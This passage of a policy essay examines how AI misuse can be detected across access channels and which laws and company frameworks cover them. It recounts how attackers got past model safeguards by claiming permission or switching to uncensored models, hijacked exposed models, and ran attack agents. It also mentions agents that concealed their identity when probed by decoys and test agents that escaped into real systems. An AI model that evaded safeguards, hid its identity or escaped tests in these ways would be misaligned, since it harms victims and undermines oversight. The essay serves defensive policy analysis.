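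A public exchange would create the greatest privacy risk of the three approaches. If companies sent it prompts, a government-backed body could build a record of what people ask AI models. A safer design would accept only indicators and tell two members when their indicators matched, leaving them to investigate. The exchange would also need strict rules for network addresses that many people share, because more contributors would mean more accidental matches.

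Reluctance to report would also remain. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. A duty to report would bring in more cases, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that broad duties can bury important reports among trivial ones and discourage voluntary warnings. Requiring reports only for confirmed intrusions, and leaving weaker signs to voluntary sharing, would reduce both problems.

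When a group runs everything on its own computers, none of the three approaches has a model provider to work with. According to the essay, more attackers are likely to do this if open models become as cost-effective as hosted ones, if safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. An exchange could still help when a group uses a hosted model for even one step, as the Chinese police user did. Otherwise, it would have to rely on victims and any cloud company whose machines the group rented.

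## Can misuse be found by watching for harm instead of access?

Downstream monitoring means looking for misuse where its effects or physical inputs appear, whichever model the person used and however they got it. A group that runs a model on its own computers still has to take steps outside the model to carry out its plans. An intruder has to get into a network, a fraudster has to collect money, and someone making a dangerous virus needs genetic material.

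### The case for looking downstream

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, makes the strongest case for watching for harm instead of access. He considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models. Safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but these users can turn to open models, which have no such limits and are already powerful enough for many purposes. Policy therefore has to focus on the effects of misuse. This argument holds even if open models are weaker than the best closed ones, as long as they are good enough for what the user wants to do.

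Watching for harm can also be less intrusive than monitoring access. A bank can block a fraudulent transfer without reading anyone's conversations with a chatbot. Banks, police and network defenders were also doing this kind of work long before language models existed.

One objection is that watching for harm is acceptable only if society can bear the first few cases. That condition may hold when a bank can refund a customer's losses, but not when someone releases a contagious virus, because nobody can recall it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that a biosecurity system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically. Other harms may never be detected. Anthropic found that a consultant had used Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The people it monitors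 may never find out, and the state that would normally investigate is the one that commissioned the platform.

Rescorla's argument also concerns sophisticated users. It gives governments a good reason to add downstream monitoring, but not to drop safeguards on hosted models, because those safeguards may still stop many other people.

| Method | What it can find, whichever model the person used | Can it show that AI was involved? |
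|---|---|---|
| Forensic study of intrusions | Malware, stolen passwords, movement through a network | Sometimes, especially if investigators recover the attacker's own files |
| Decoy systems | Attackers who look for exposed computers | Often, if an agent sends its instructions or behaves in a recognisable way |
| Monitoring of criminal forums | Tools on sale and what buyers want | It shows interest in AI, but rarely its use in a particular attack |
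| Action by platforms and payment companies | Fake accounts, deceptive apps, suspicious payments | Rarely |
| Screening of DNA orders | Requests for dangerous genetic sequences | No |
| Public incident databases | Harms that somebody has reported | Only if somebody has already established it |

Stopping a harm often doesn't require knowing whether AI was involved. But developers need to know this when deciding whether to tighten their safeguards, as do governments when deciding whether to restrict a model.

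### Forensic evidence

After an intrusion, investigators reconstruct what happened from the victim's logs and any malware left behind. This can reveal a break-in whichever model the attacker used, but AI's role is often unclear. Occasionally the malware contains evidence of AI use. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, malware called LAMEHUG queries language models during an attack to generate new code. A victim could notice its own computers contacting a model's host, but would see no such traffic if the attacker used AI only before the attack.

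Inhuman speed is another clue, but a weak one, because ordinary automated tools are fast too. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems that escape human control. It rated continuous, inhumanly paced activity as weak evidence because such activity is easy to mimic.

The best evidence comes from prompt logs that Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini left on attackers' own machines. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes these logs, which were collected by Talos, Cisco's threat research group. The users were writing malware, expanding criminal campaigns or looking for software flaws. Safeguards did little to stop them, and most of the time they only had to claim they had permission. One person gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task.

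These logs probably overrepresent careless people, because a more cautious attacker would delete them or keep investigators away from the machine. They also come from people who used cloud-based models, so they can't show how many others ran a model themselves.

Forensic records can settle questions that a developer's report leaves open. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025 only through its own monitoring. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that the disclosure contained no technical traces others could search for, and that independent researchers disputed it. Within weeks, a single operator began breaking into nine Mexican government agencies using a similar setup, and this time investigators recovered a forensic record. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* notes, however, that most attacks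 never become public and that many victims don't investigate deeply enough to establish whether AI was involved.

### Decoys

A honeypot is a decoy system that defenders put online to attract attackers and record what they do. In 2026, the security company Symantec set one up to imitate an unprotected AI service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the honeypot had recorded over 127,000 external requests from tens of thousands of addresses by the time Symantec published its findings on October 21.

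Most of these requests were exploratory. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes searches for available models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files. The important find was one agent's full instructions, which its operators had sent to the decoy expecting a real model to carry them out. The instructions included about 74 tools, for jobs such as scanning the internet, stealing databases and controlling hijacked computers, and allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a script that installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

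Symantec saw the attack as a model host would, because the attackers were trying to use this decoy as their model. Symantec read the prompts directly, so there was no doubt that AI was involved. But the decoy never ran the attackers' tools, so the instructions show what the operators wanted, not whether the agent worked. The 100,000 steps were a limit, not a count of steps taken. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec's report doesn't give the number of attackers behind the requests or the number of victims they compromised. The number of attackers can't be inferred from the number of addresses, because one operator can use many.

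An earlier decoy shows that heavy traffic through a stolen account doesn't necessarily mean cyberattacks. In 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to its own account on Amazon's Bedrock. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that about 40 days later, the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days. The vast majority were sexual role-play, apparently from customers of a chatbot service running on stolen access.

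*Bring Your Own Agent* (Zenity Labs, 2026) describes three operators who tried to use the lab's decoy servers between March and May 2026. Two were running known frameworks for automated security testing, and the third had a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals. These cases show that people connect attack software to strangers' models, though three cases are too few to show how common this is.

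Other decoys imitate a victim's system. The defender sees only what an agent does to the system and must work out which model is behind it. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoys that withhold something an attacker wants, such as server passwords, until the agent completes paperwork. One requires the agent to name its model and write entries for a maintenance log. A classifier breaks the writing into fragments of two to five characters and compares their frequencies with those in samples from known models. To identify the scaffold, a decoy might delay its response and measure how long the agent waits before giving up.

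In tests on two decoys, this method picked the right model from 15 candidates in 90–92% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. A separate test picked the right scaffold from four in 92% of cases. Agents declared the true model at some point in 89% of runs. In 32% of runs they gave a false name, either alongside the true one or in place of it. When agents were told to conceal their identity, the names they gave became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify the model.

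Identifying the model can help an investigator work out which hosts might have logs of the attack, but it doesn't identify the person behind it. The method depends on agents falling for the decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a testing agent that recognised 97% of open-source decoys when its instructions included clues to look for, compared with 19% without them.

### Criminal forums

The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports these changes over the period:

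| Subject | Change in mentions |
|---|---|
| AI agents, hidden instructions that hijack them, and a protocol that connects them to tools | Up 67% |
| AI in general | Up 45% |
| Phishing | Down 8.5% |
| Branded criminal chatbots, such as WormGPT | Down 8.7% |
| Ransomware | Down 49% |

Comparing AI with other subjects was a sensible check, because busier forums should have had more discussion of ransomware too. But posts about a crime can fall even when the crime itself doesn't, and police takedowns and moves to private channels probably explain part of the fall in ransomware posts. The rise in AI posts is likewise evidence of interest, not of a 45% rise in AI-assisted attacks.

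Bitsight found a sharp rise in mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek. Members of Chinese- and Russian-language forums rank models by how readily they comply with requests. These signs give some early warning that misusers may be leaving monitored services.

Sellers' claims are much weaker evidence. One seller offered a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, and claimed it had made 1,072 findings across 199 scanned computers. The numbers came from the seller's own dashboard, and Bitsight couldn't verify them. A finding also isn't necessarily a break-in, since scanners report even minor faults that nobody can exploit.

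Some products sold as hacking AI are fraudulent. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that researchers from the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of one such product. They found an ordinary open Mistral model that summarised public articles about cybersecurity and had been instructed to pretend it had no restrictions. The advertised network scanning and shape-changing viruses did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered but only about 200 had paid, so the number of users would have been a poor measure of demand and an even poorer measure of harm.

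Forum posts seem to show more about how people try to get uncensored AI than about what they do with it. CNews' *Теневой ИИ* (2026) reports that BI.ZONE, another Russian security company, analysed over 7,400 posts about AI and found that 77% were about getting past the restrictions on public models, 22% were about uncensored models, and only about 1% were about using AI at particular stages of an attack. Sophos' *AI in the underground* found people asking each other for basic help with setup and access. Skilled attackers rarely share their methods on forums, so these posts over-represent beginners and the people who sell to them.

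### Platforms, app stores and payments

Social media companies can remove a network of fake accounts whether people or models wrote the posts. They can look at when the accounts were created, how they behave together and what other users report. The text itself is less helpful. Rescorla warns that much malicious AI-generated content can't be reliably detected, and sees more promise in helping honest publishers prove where their material came from.

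A fraud that Anthropic uncovered in 2026 shows what different companies can see. A Chinese studio ran over 20 dating apps that claimed all their profiles were real people but used Claude to play most of them. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the apps more convincing.

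Each conversation with the model looked like ordinary role-play and showed no sign of the payments or the false advertising. Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, could see the apps, but the studio had designed them to behave differently during review and to hide how they took payments. Anthropic connected the conversations and shared details of the apps with both companies. Anthropic could ban the studio's accounts, but only Apple and Google could remove the apps from their stores. Removal would hurt the studio even if it switched to another model.

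Payment companies have a further advantage in cases like this, because a fraudster has to collect money somehow. But unusual payments are often innocent. A village hall raising money for a new roof might suddenly receive hundreds of small payments from strangers, and a company that freezes the hall's account could delay the repairs. Payment companies should look for other evidence, such as complaints from customers, before they freeze an account.

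### Screening DNA orders

In biology, orders for synthetic DNA and RNA are a useful physical checkpoint. Companies make these molecules from a sequence that the customer sends as text. Before making one, a company can compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. It can then fill, delay or refuse the order. Screening doesn't show whether AI helped to design the sequence, but the company doesn't need to know that to make its decision.

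AI makes screening harder because new design tools could produce a sequence that works like a known toxin without closely resembling it. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that a US standard would shift from resemblance to function on October 13, requiring companies to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to comply.

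Many large DNA companies screen voluntarily, but others don't, so a customer refused by one company may find another that doesn't screen. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says that the new American policy applies to federally funded science and that Congress would have to extend it to everyone else. A bipartisan Senate bill would do something similar, and a narrower bill has been proposed in the House. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. Their support is welcome, but it commits them to little because the burden would fall mainly on the DNA companies.

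American rules alone would leave a large gap, because China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. She suggests that the US could spread screening without a treaty by requiring it of any company that sells to American customers. This would probably work for exporters that value the American market, but not for a company that sells only in its own country.

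### Incident databases

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm involving AI. Bollinger and colleagues rate them highly feasible to monitor but only moderately valuable for detecting loss of control. They are probably no better for detecting misuse, because a database can include a harm only after somebody notices it, connects it to AI and reports it. Legal duties to report would add cases, but the databases would still be more useful for studying trends than for stopping an operation in progress.

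Even a trend can mislead if a database mixes different kinds of incidents. Positive Technologies and ITMO University analysed 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks and found autonomous or nearly autonomous activity in five. These five included criminal operations, lawful searches for software flaws, and tests in which agents escaped and broke into real systems. Databases need to record who was responsible and whether they meant harm, or a rise in accidents could be mistaken for a rise in crime.

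### Will developers' logs become less informative?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay from June 2026, compares six sources of intelligence on how attackers use AI:

| Source | What it shows | Main weakness | What could make it less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models' cyber skills | What models can do under controlled conditions | Real networks are messier and have active defenders | Models solve new tests almost as soon as they appear |
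| Defenders' use of AI to find flaws | What models can do to real software | Companies publish selectively | Commercial interests may restrict it further |
| Open-source attack tools | Strategies anyone can copy | Skilled attackers may have better private tools | Authors may stop publishing them |
| Criminal forums | Demand, prices and opinions | They miss skilled attackers | Discussions may move to private channels |
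| Incident forensics | What happened in a real attack | AI's part is hard to establish | Attackers and their models may hide it better |
| Hosts' logs | Exactly what someone asked a model to do | They miss privately run models | Attackers may leave hosted models |

The essay rates hosts' logs as the clearest and most detailed of the six, but predicts that they will become less informative as more attackers run open models or split their work among several companies. It argues that the prospects are better for tracking what AI can do than for tracking how attackers use it, especially the most skilled ones. It therefore calls on governments and charities to fund better forensic tools and decoys designed for AI agents.

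The evidence since June is mixed. Bitsight's forum posts and the switch to an uncensored model in the Talos logs both fit the prediction. But many attackers, including buyers of stolen keys, still go to considerable trouble to use hosted models. Symantec's decoy also attracted people who wanted someone else to pay for their computing, which they would have to pay for themselves if they ran a large model privately. Hosts' logs will probably cover a smaller share of attacks but still be of some use.

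Forensics and decoys may not fill the gap. According to the essay, attackers could fake the signs investigators rely on, and models are likely to get better at avoiding detection. Government-run decoys would at least give governments some evidence without relying on private companies to share it.

### Intrusion, fraud and biology

Downstream monitoring works fairly well against intrusions because the attacker has to enter the victim's network, where the owner can install alarms. The main problem is how fast attackers can move. In one case Anthropic investigated, criminals went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An alarm read the next morning would be too late for that company, but it could still protect the next target if the company shares what it learned.

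Fraud is even better suited to downstream monitoring. It usually needs many victims and a way to receive their money, so early complaints can help stop later losses. The first victims still lose money, and some are too embarrassed to complain, but banks and platforms can often act before most of the harm has happened.

Serious biological misuse may cause no visible harm until someone releases a pathogen or has an accident. Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for virus or toxin research that could help either medicine or weapons development. Anthropic found all five through its own monitoring. It doesn't say that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

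Downstream monitoring would probably have missed these cases or found them much later. The researchers appeared to be working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, so a DNA company that checked their credentials might well have approved an order. One group probably had virus samples already. There was also no victim or incident to report.

Through monitoring, Anthropic learned of possible misuse early but had limited control over it. In one case, a platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and it sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days. In another case, safeguards limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which helped mainly with clerical work. In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application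 in about an hour, and the classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

Looking for intent in such work also means examining many innocent people. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that content filters can't separate good uses from bad in these fields, and that developers should offer advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. It also uses the cases to defend data retention, which some of its customers resist. The cases support vetting and data retention for hosted models, but neither measure affects someone who downloads a model.

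DNA screening is most useful against a novice who has a downloaded model but no access to a laboratory's samples. No host can read the questions this person asks the model, but a DNA company may still see the novice's DNA order.

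## Which channels do current laws and company policies cover?

Most AI laws apply to whoever trained the model, whereas DNA screening rules apply to whoever sells the DNA. Which AI developers are covered depends largely on how much computing power the training took. Ansari points out that the EU's AI Act, an American order that President Trump later revoked and Britain's emerging code all work this way, and that none attaches duties to the computing that later answers users' requests. A law can therefore cover a model without requiring anyone to monitor most of the channels through which people reach it.

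### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights, and track and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but they still have these duties if their model poses systemic risk.

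The Act does not specify how a developer should monitor a model after release. The safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does, for developers that choose to sign it. Signatories agree to monitor their models, including inside any products they run. For other channels, the code suggests methods such as privacy-preserving logs, incident report forms, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums. Signatories also agree to make it easier for companies that build on or modify their models to report incidents, and to look for incidents in police and media reports. The code therefore covers third-party apps and downloaded copies, but mostly through what other people notice and report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

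Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large, which usually means it used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning a model only to remove its refusals takes far less computing power than that.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

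The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that both laws share a core of frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports with Illinois' SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature at the time of the comparison. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, also finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

Neither the California nor the New York law requires a developer to monitor its users continuously. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so an open-weight developer has to publish the same report as a closed one, but it doesn't have to find out what people do with their copies.

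### China

China's main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API, whether or not they trained the model. A company that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must act against that user, keep records and report to the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adds screening of what users type, but compliance is voluntary.

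The Interim Measures do not cover a developer that publishes weights but runs no public service. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), which Chinese standards bodies wrote with the internet regulator's guidance, warns that flaws in an open-source model can spread to everything people build from it. But the framework is not binding and does not require anyone to track copies of a model.

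Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model and offers it as a chatbot to customers of 3,000 bookshops. It has no duties under the California and New York laws, because it trained nothing, or under the EU's systemic-risk rules. In China, the company itself would have to deal with illegal use. The Chinese rule covers a channel that the Western laws miss, but "illegal activity" in China includes political speech, so it also makes private companies report dissidents. Another country could place the duty on the same companies without copying China's list of what they must report.

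In the table, "none" marks a gap in an instrument's duties to watch for misuse of general-purpose models.

| Instrument and status | Who carries the duty | Trigger | Continuous monitoring | Incident reports | Open weights | Models altered by others | Duties on other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developer | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Tracking of incidents; no method set | Without undue delay | Covered above the threshold | Covered after a large change | None on hosts, app makers or compute providers |
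| EU code's safety chapter, voluntary | Developers that sign | Same as the Act | Yes, with a choice of methods | Within 2–15 days, depending on the harm | Covered | Signatories help modifiers to report | None |
| SB 53, in force | Developer | 10²⁶ operations; revenue for the heaviest duties | None | Within 15 days | Same duties as closed models | No clear rule for small changes | None |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer | Similar to SB 53 | None | Within 72 hours | Same duties as closed models | No clear rule for small changes | None |
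| China's Interim Measures, in force | Whoever offers the service | Offering it to the public in mainland China | Screening, under a recommended standard | After discovering illegal use | None for publishing weights alone | Covered once somebody offers them as a service | None on companies that only rent out hardware |
| China's Framework 2.0, guidance | Nobody is bound | None | Recommended | Recommended | Discussed as a risk | Discussed as a risk | None |

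The last column leaves out laws with a different purpose. For example, the EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and the US has proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers.

### What counts as an incident

Duties to report incidents cover only some misuse. For example, a criminal might use a hosted model to break into a hospital, and a patient might die because doctors can't open her records. A developer that had signed the EU code would have ten days to report the death after it began to suspect that its model had played a part. In California, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it, because the state defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

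Most of the misuse that AI companies describe in their reports would fall below the American threshold. The laws also barely cover stolen access. Theft of a model's weights can count as a critical safety incident, though in California only if someone dies or is hurt. Theft of a customer's API key doesn't count, because it lets the thief use the model without obtaining its weights.

A high reporting threshold has advantages, since a state office would learn nothing useful from a report on each of Anthropic's millions of bans. But the espionage campaign that Anthropic chose to disclose in November 2025 was more serious than the misuse behind an ordinary ban and less serious than a billion-dollar disaster.

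### Three bills before Congress

None of the main federal proposals is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them and finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which would set up evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. All three would also leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Stage in early December 2026 | Who carries the main duties | Before release | After release |
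|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Introduced in July; sponsor revising it | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | A public report on the model | Incident reports within 72 hours; continuing outside assessment of the largest developers |
| MONITOR | Introduced December 3 | Developers of advanced models | Government approval, with checks by independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models |
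| SAFE AI | Discussion draft | Developers of frontier models | Tests by government evaluators, including before internal use | Incident reports; emergency orders to halt a model |

FRONTIER is the furthest along, though not by much. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand. The full text had not appeared by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

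The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. All developers above the computing threshold would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new model. "Large" ones, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to follow a published safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the government. "Very large" ones, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously and report at least every six months. The assessment covers the developer's "risk-monitoring", so an assessor could ask whether the company watches its models on partners' clouds, though the text doesn't require this.

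FRONTIER would treat publishing the weights of an existing model, or letting customers fine-tune it, as a possible "substantial modification". If the change called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to publish a new report. This would usefully make developers think about a new channel before opening it, since they can't close it afterwards if it involves downloads.

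The text is less clear about models altered by outsiders. It counts the computing power used for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so a hobbyist's altered copy of a very large model might count as a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used that much computing power to train such a model, and the hobbyist hasn't. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball resolves this by treating anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model as the developer of the new version. It also names the ways of distributing a model, including downloads, hosted access and copies on a user's device, which is closer to a list of channels than anything in FRONTIER. However, Ball's proposal isn't before Congress, and a duty on every fine-tuner would be hard to enforce.

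FRONTIER's July text would also exclude harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This would protect a developer whose model wrote the emails for an attack that someone else's program carried out. It could also lead to disputes over whether the model materially contributed to any attack that depended on good scaffolding.

The other two bills would focus more on the decision to release a model. If MONITOR's approval requirement covers the publication of weights, it would matter most for open models, because developers cannot withdraw weights once they publish them. According to Hashim and colleagues, developers in effect already need approval under the administration's current approach, and MONITOR would formalise this.

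Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strictest of the three. It has one Republican and two Democratic backers. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties as parts of the bill. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. That provision fits an agent that breaks out of a test better than one that follows a criminal's instructions. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

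The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower proposal, could miss open models because of its revenue threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the act would apply to systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year for an operator offering them to others. A developer that gives its weights away might never reach that revenue, however many people download them.

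Federal oversight rests largely on agreements. An executive order in June set up voluntary vetting of advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that a September accord between President Trump and the heads of several AI companies focused on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. A White House group has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

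### What companies promise to watch

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it doesn't list the channels a framework must cover. If a company promises to monitor its models on other companies' platforms, the state can enforce that promise, but SB 53 doesn't otherwise require such monitoring.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came closest to addressing channels directly. For models that needed the policy's stronger protections, Anthropic committed to plan its monitoring, including any logs it had to keep, and to document how a model would meet the same standard on a partner's platform with different safeguards. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the retention rule for Fable and Mythos is in Anthropic's product terms instead.

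OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists usage monitoring as one possible safeguard against malicious users, alongside refusals and restricting some abilities to trusted customers. It doesn't list the channels those users might use. Under certain conditions, it also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar safeguards. An open-weight release by another company could therefore lead OpenAI to weaken the safeguards on a channel it monitors.

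Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is similar to OpenAI's. It lists misuse monitoring and account moderation as example mitigations and bases the security of model weights on how dangerous the model is. Monitoring and moderation both work on services that Google runs.

For open weights, companies' main commitment concerns whether to release a model. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta said it would not release a model it judged to pose high risk, and would stop developing one that posed critical risk. Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework for open-weight developers focuses more on what happens after release.

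These safety frameworks mostly concern disasters, so they weren't designed to catch dating-app fraud. Retention policies and cloud contracts more often determine whether anyone reads a suspicious request, and a company can change those quickly. Within about six months of Fable 5's launch on Bedrock, AWS had taken over the review of its traffic from Anthropic, a change that a regulator reading only the safety frameworks would have missed.

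### Why the duties fall on developers

Frontier AI developers are few and easy to identify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and suggests that with so few, government assessors might test their models faster than a new private industry could. Developers are easy to identify because training at this scale is very expensive and leaves records. Under FRONTIER, the government would publish a list of the large ones. Apps that use language models are too numerous for a regulator to list.

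The third reason, that developers hold the logs, is the weakest. Developers do hold them for ChatGPT and Claude.ai, but Microsoft keeps the records for OpenAI's models on Azure, and the developer has no logs when someone runs a downloaded model on a rented server. Laws that assume the developer is best placed to monitor misuse therefore fit the industry of 2023 better than that of 2026.

Developers can also get a highly capable model without crossing a computing threshold. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to do this: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power on each answer. With the last method, a developer might need only 10²⁴ training operations for an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. FRONTIER's July text would let the regulator raise its threshold but not lower it. This would keep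 the rules from reaching small developers as computing gets cheaper, but it would also stop the regulator from lowering the threshold to cover smaller models with dangerous abilities.

Ansari still regards the thresholds as a useful first filter, and that seems right. They identify developers whose models deserve testing, but were not designed to find customers who misuse those models.

### Extending the duties

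The strongest case for new duties concerns companies that host open-weight models, because they can read the requests and the developer can't. A host that discovered a serious attack on its service could preserve the logs and tell the authorities, as the developer of a closed model can, without anyone having to monitor private computers. The American state laws impose no duties on such a host unless it also trained a frontier model.

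App makers are harder to regulate. They often know which user sent a request when the host may not, but there are far too many for a regulator to inspect, and most have no staff who could investigate an intrusion. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who call companies that modify or build on models an essential part of the chain but would start with voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating those companies directly. That order makes sense for a small bookshop with a chatbot, but companies that sell attack-testing agents to thousands of strangers are a good reason not to delay direct regulation too long.

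Compute providers know less about what a customer is doing, so a duty to detect misuse would push them to guess or to demand access to data they don't currently look at. A duty to keep accurate billing records and answer lawful requests would be much less of a burden.

Privacy is the strongest objection to extending duties to any of these companies. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. If a law fined hosts for each missed case, they would have reason to store everything and report too much. A duty that began only when a host had good evidence of serious harm would avoid most of this, but a host could then avoid the duty by not looking for evidence.

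Heavy regulation of hosts might also push misusers to hosts abroad or to their own machines, and drive away honest customers who dislike the checks. Ansari cites Gomes's argument that restricting open-weight models without parallel controls on hardware only moves the risk. This is a reason to expect modest results from a duty on hosts, but not to exempt them, since many misusers still choose hosted models when they could download one.

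Congress could begin with incident reports. FRONTIER's July text would create a confidential system through which developers and members of the public could report critical safety incidents. A host or a hospital could use it without a new legal duty to report. But the regulator would have to review developers' reports, not anyone else's.

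## How should a regime choose which channels to watch?

A monitoring regime, meaning the governments and companies that together decide who looks for misuse, can't watch every channel closely. Skilled investigators are scarce, and each new check exposes more innocent people's requests to strangers. The regime has to decide where extra monitoring would prevent the most harm relative to the investigators' time it uses and the privacy it takes away.

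### Six questions about each channel

- How capable are the models that people can reach through it?
- How severe could the misuse be?
- How much misuse passes through it?
- What could an observer detect, and stop in time?
- What would monitoring cost innocent users?
- Where would misusers go next?

The choice depends on more than how much misuse passes through each channel. Half of all misuse might pass through one channel, but adding an investigator there would achieve little if the host already caught nearly everyone responsible. Detection is also worth less when the observer can't act on it. A company that rents out chips might find a customer's activity odd, but it has little reason to end the rental if it can't tell an attack from legitimate work such as transcribing audio.

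Severity depends mainly on what people do with a model, so it varies within every channel. Several of the other answers differ between channels:

| Channel | Models people can reach | What an observer could stop | Main cost to innocent users | Where a blocked misuser could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The best on public sale | One request or one account | The developer stores and sometimes reads private requests | A rival, a relay or an open-weight model |
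| Clouds and third-party apps | Mostly the same | A whole business customer; one user if the app maker helps | Confidential business data reaches another company | Another app or cloud |
| Stolen or resold access | Mostly the same, though some sellers substitute weaker ones | A key or a pool of accounts | Owners lose service; more people face identity checks | Another reseller |
| Hosted open-weight models | Some months behind the best | One request or one account | The host stores and sometimes reads private requests | Another host of the same model |
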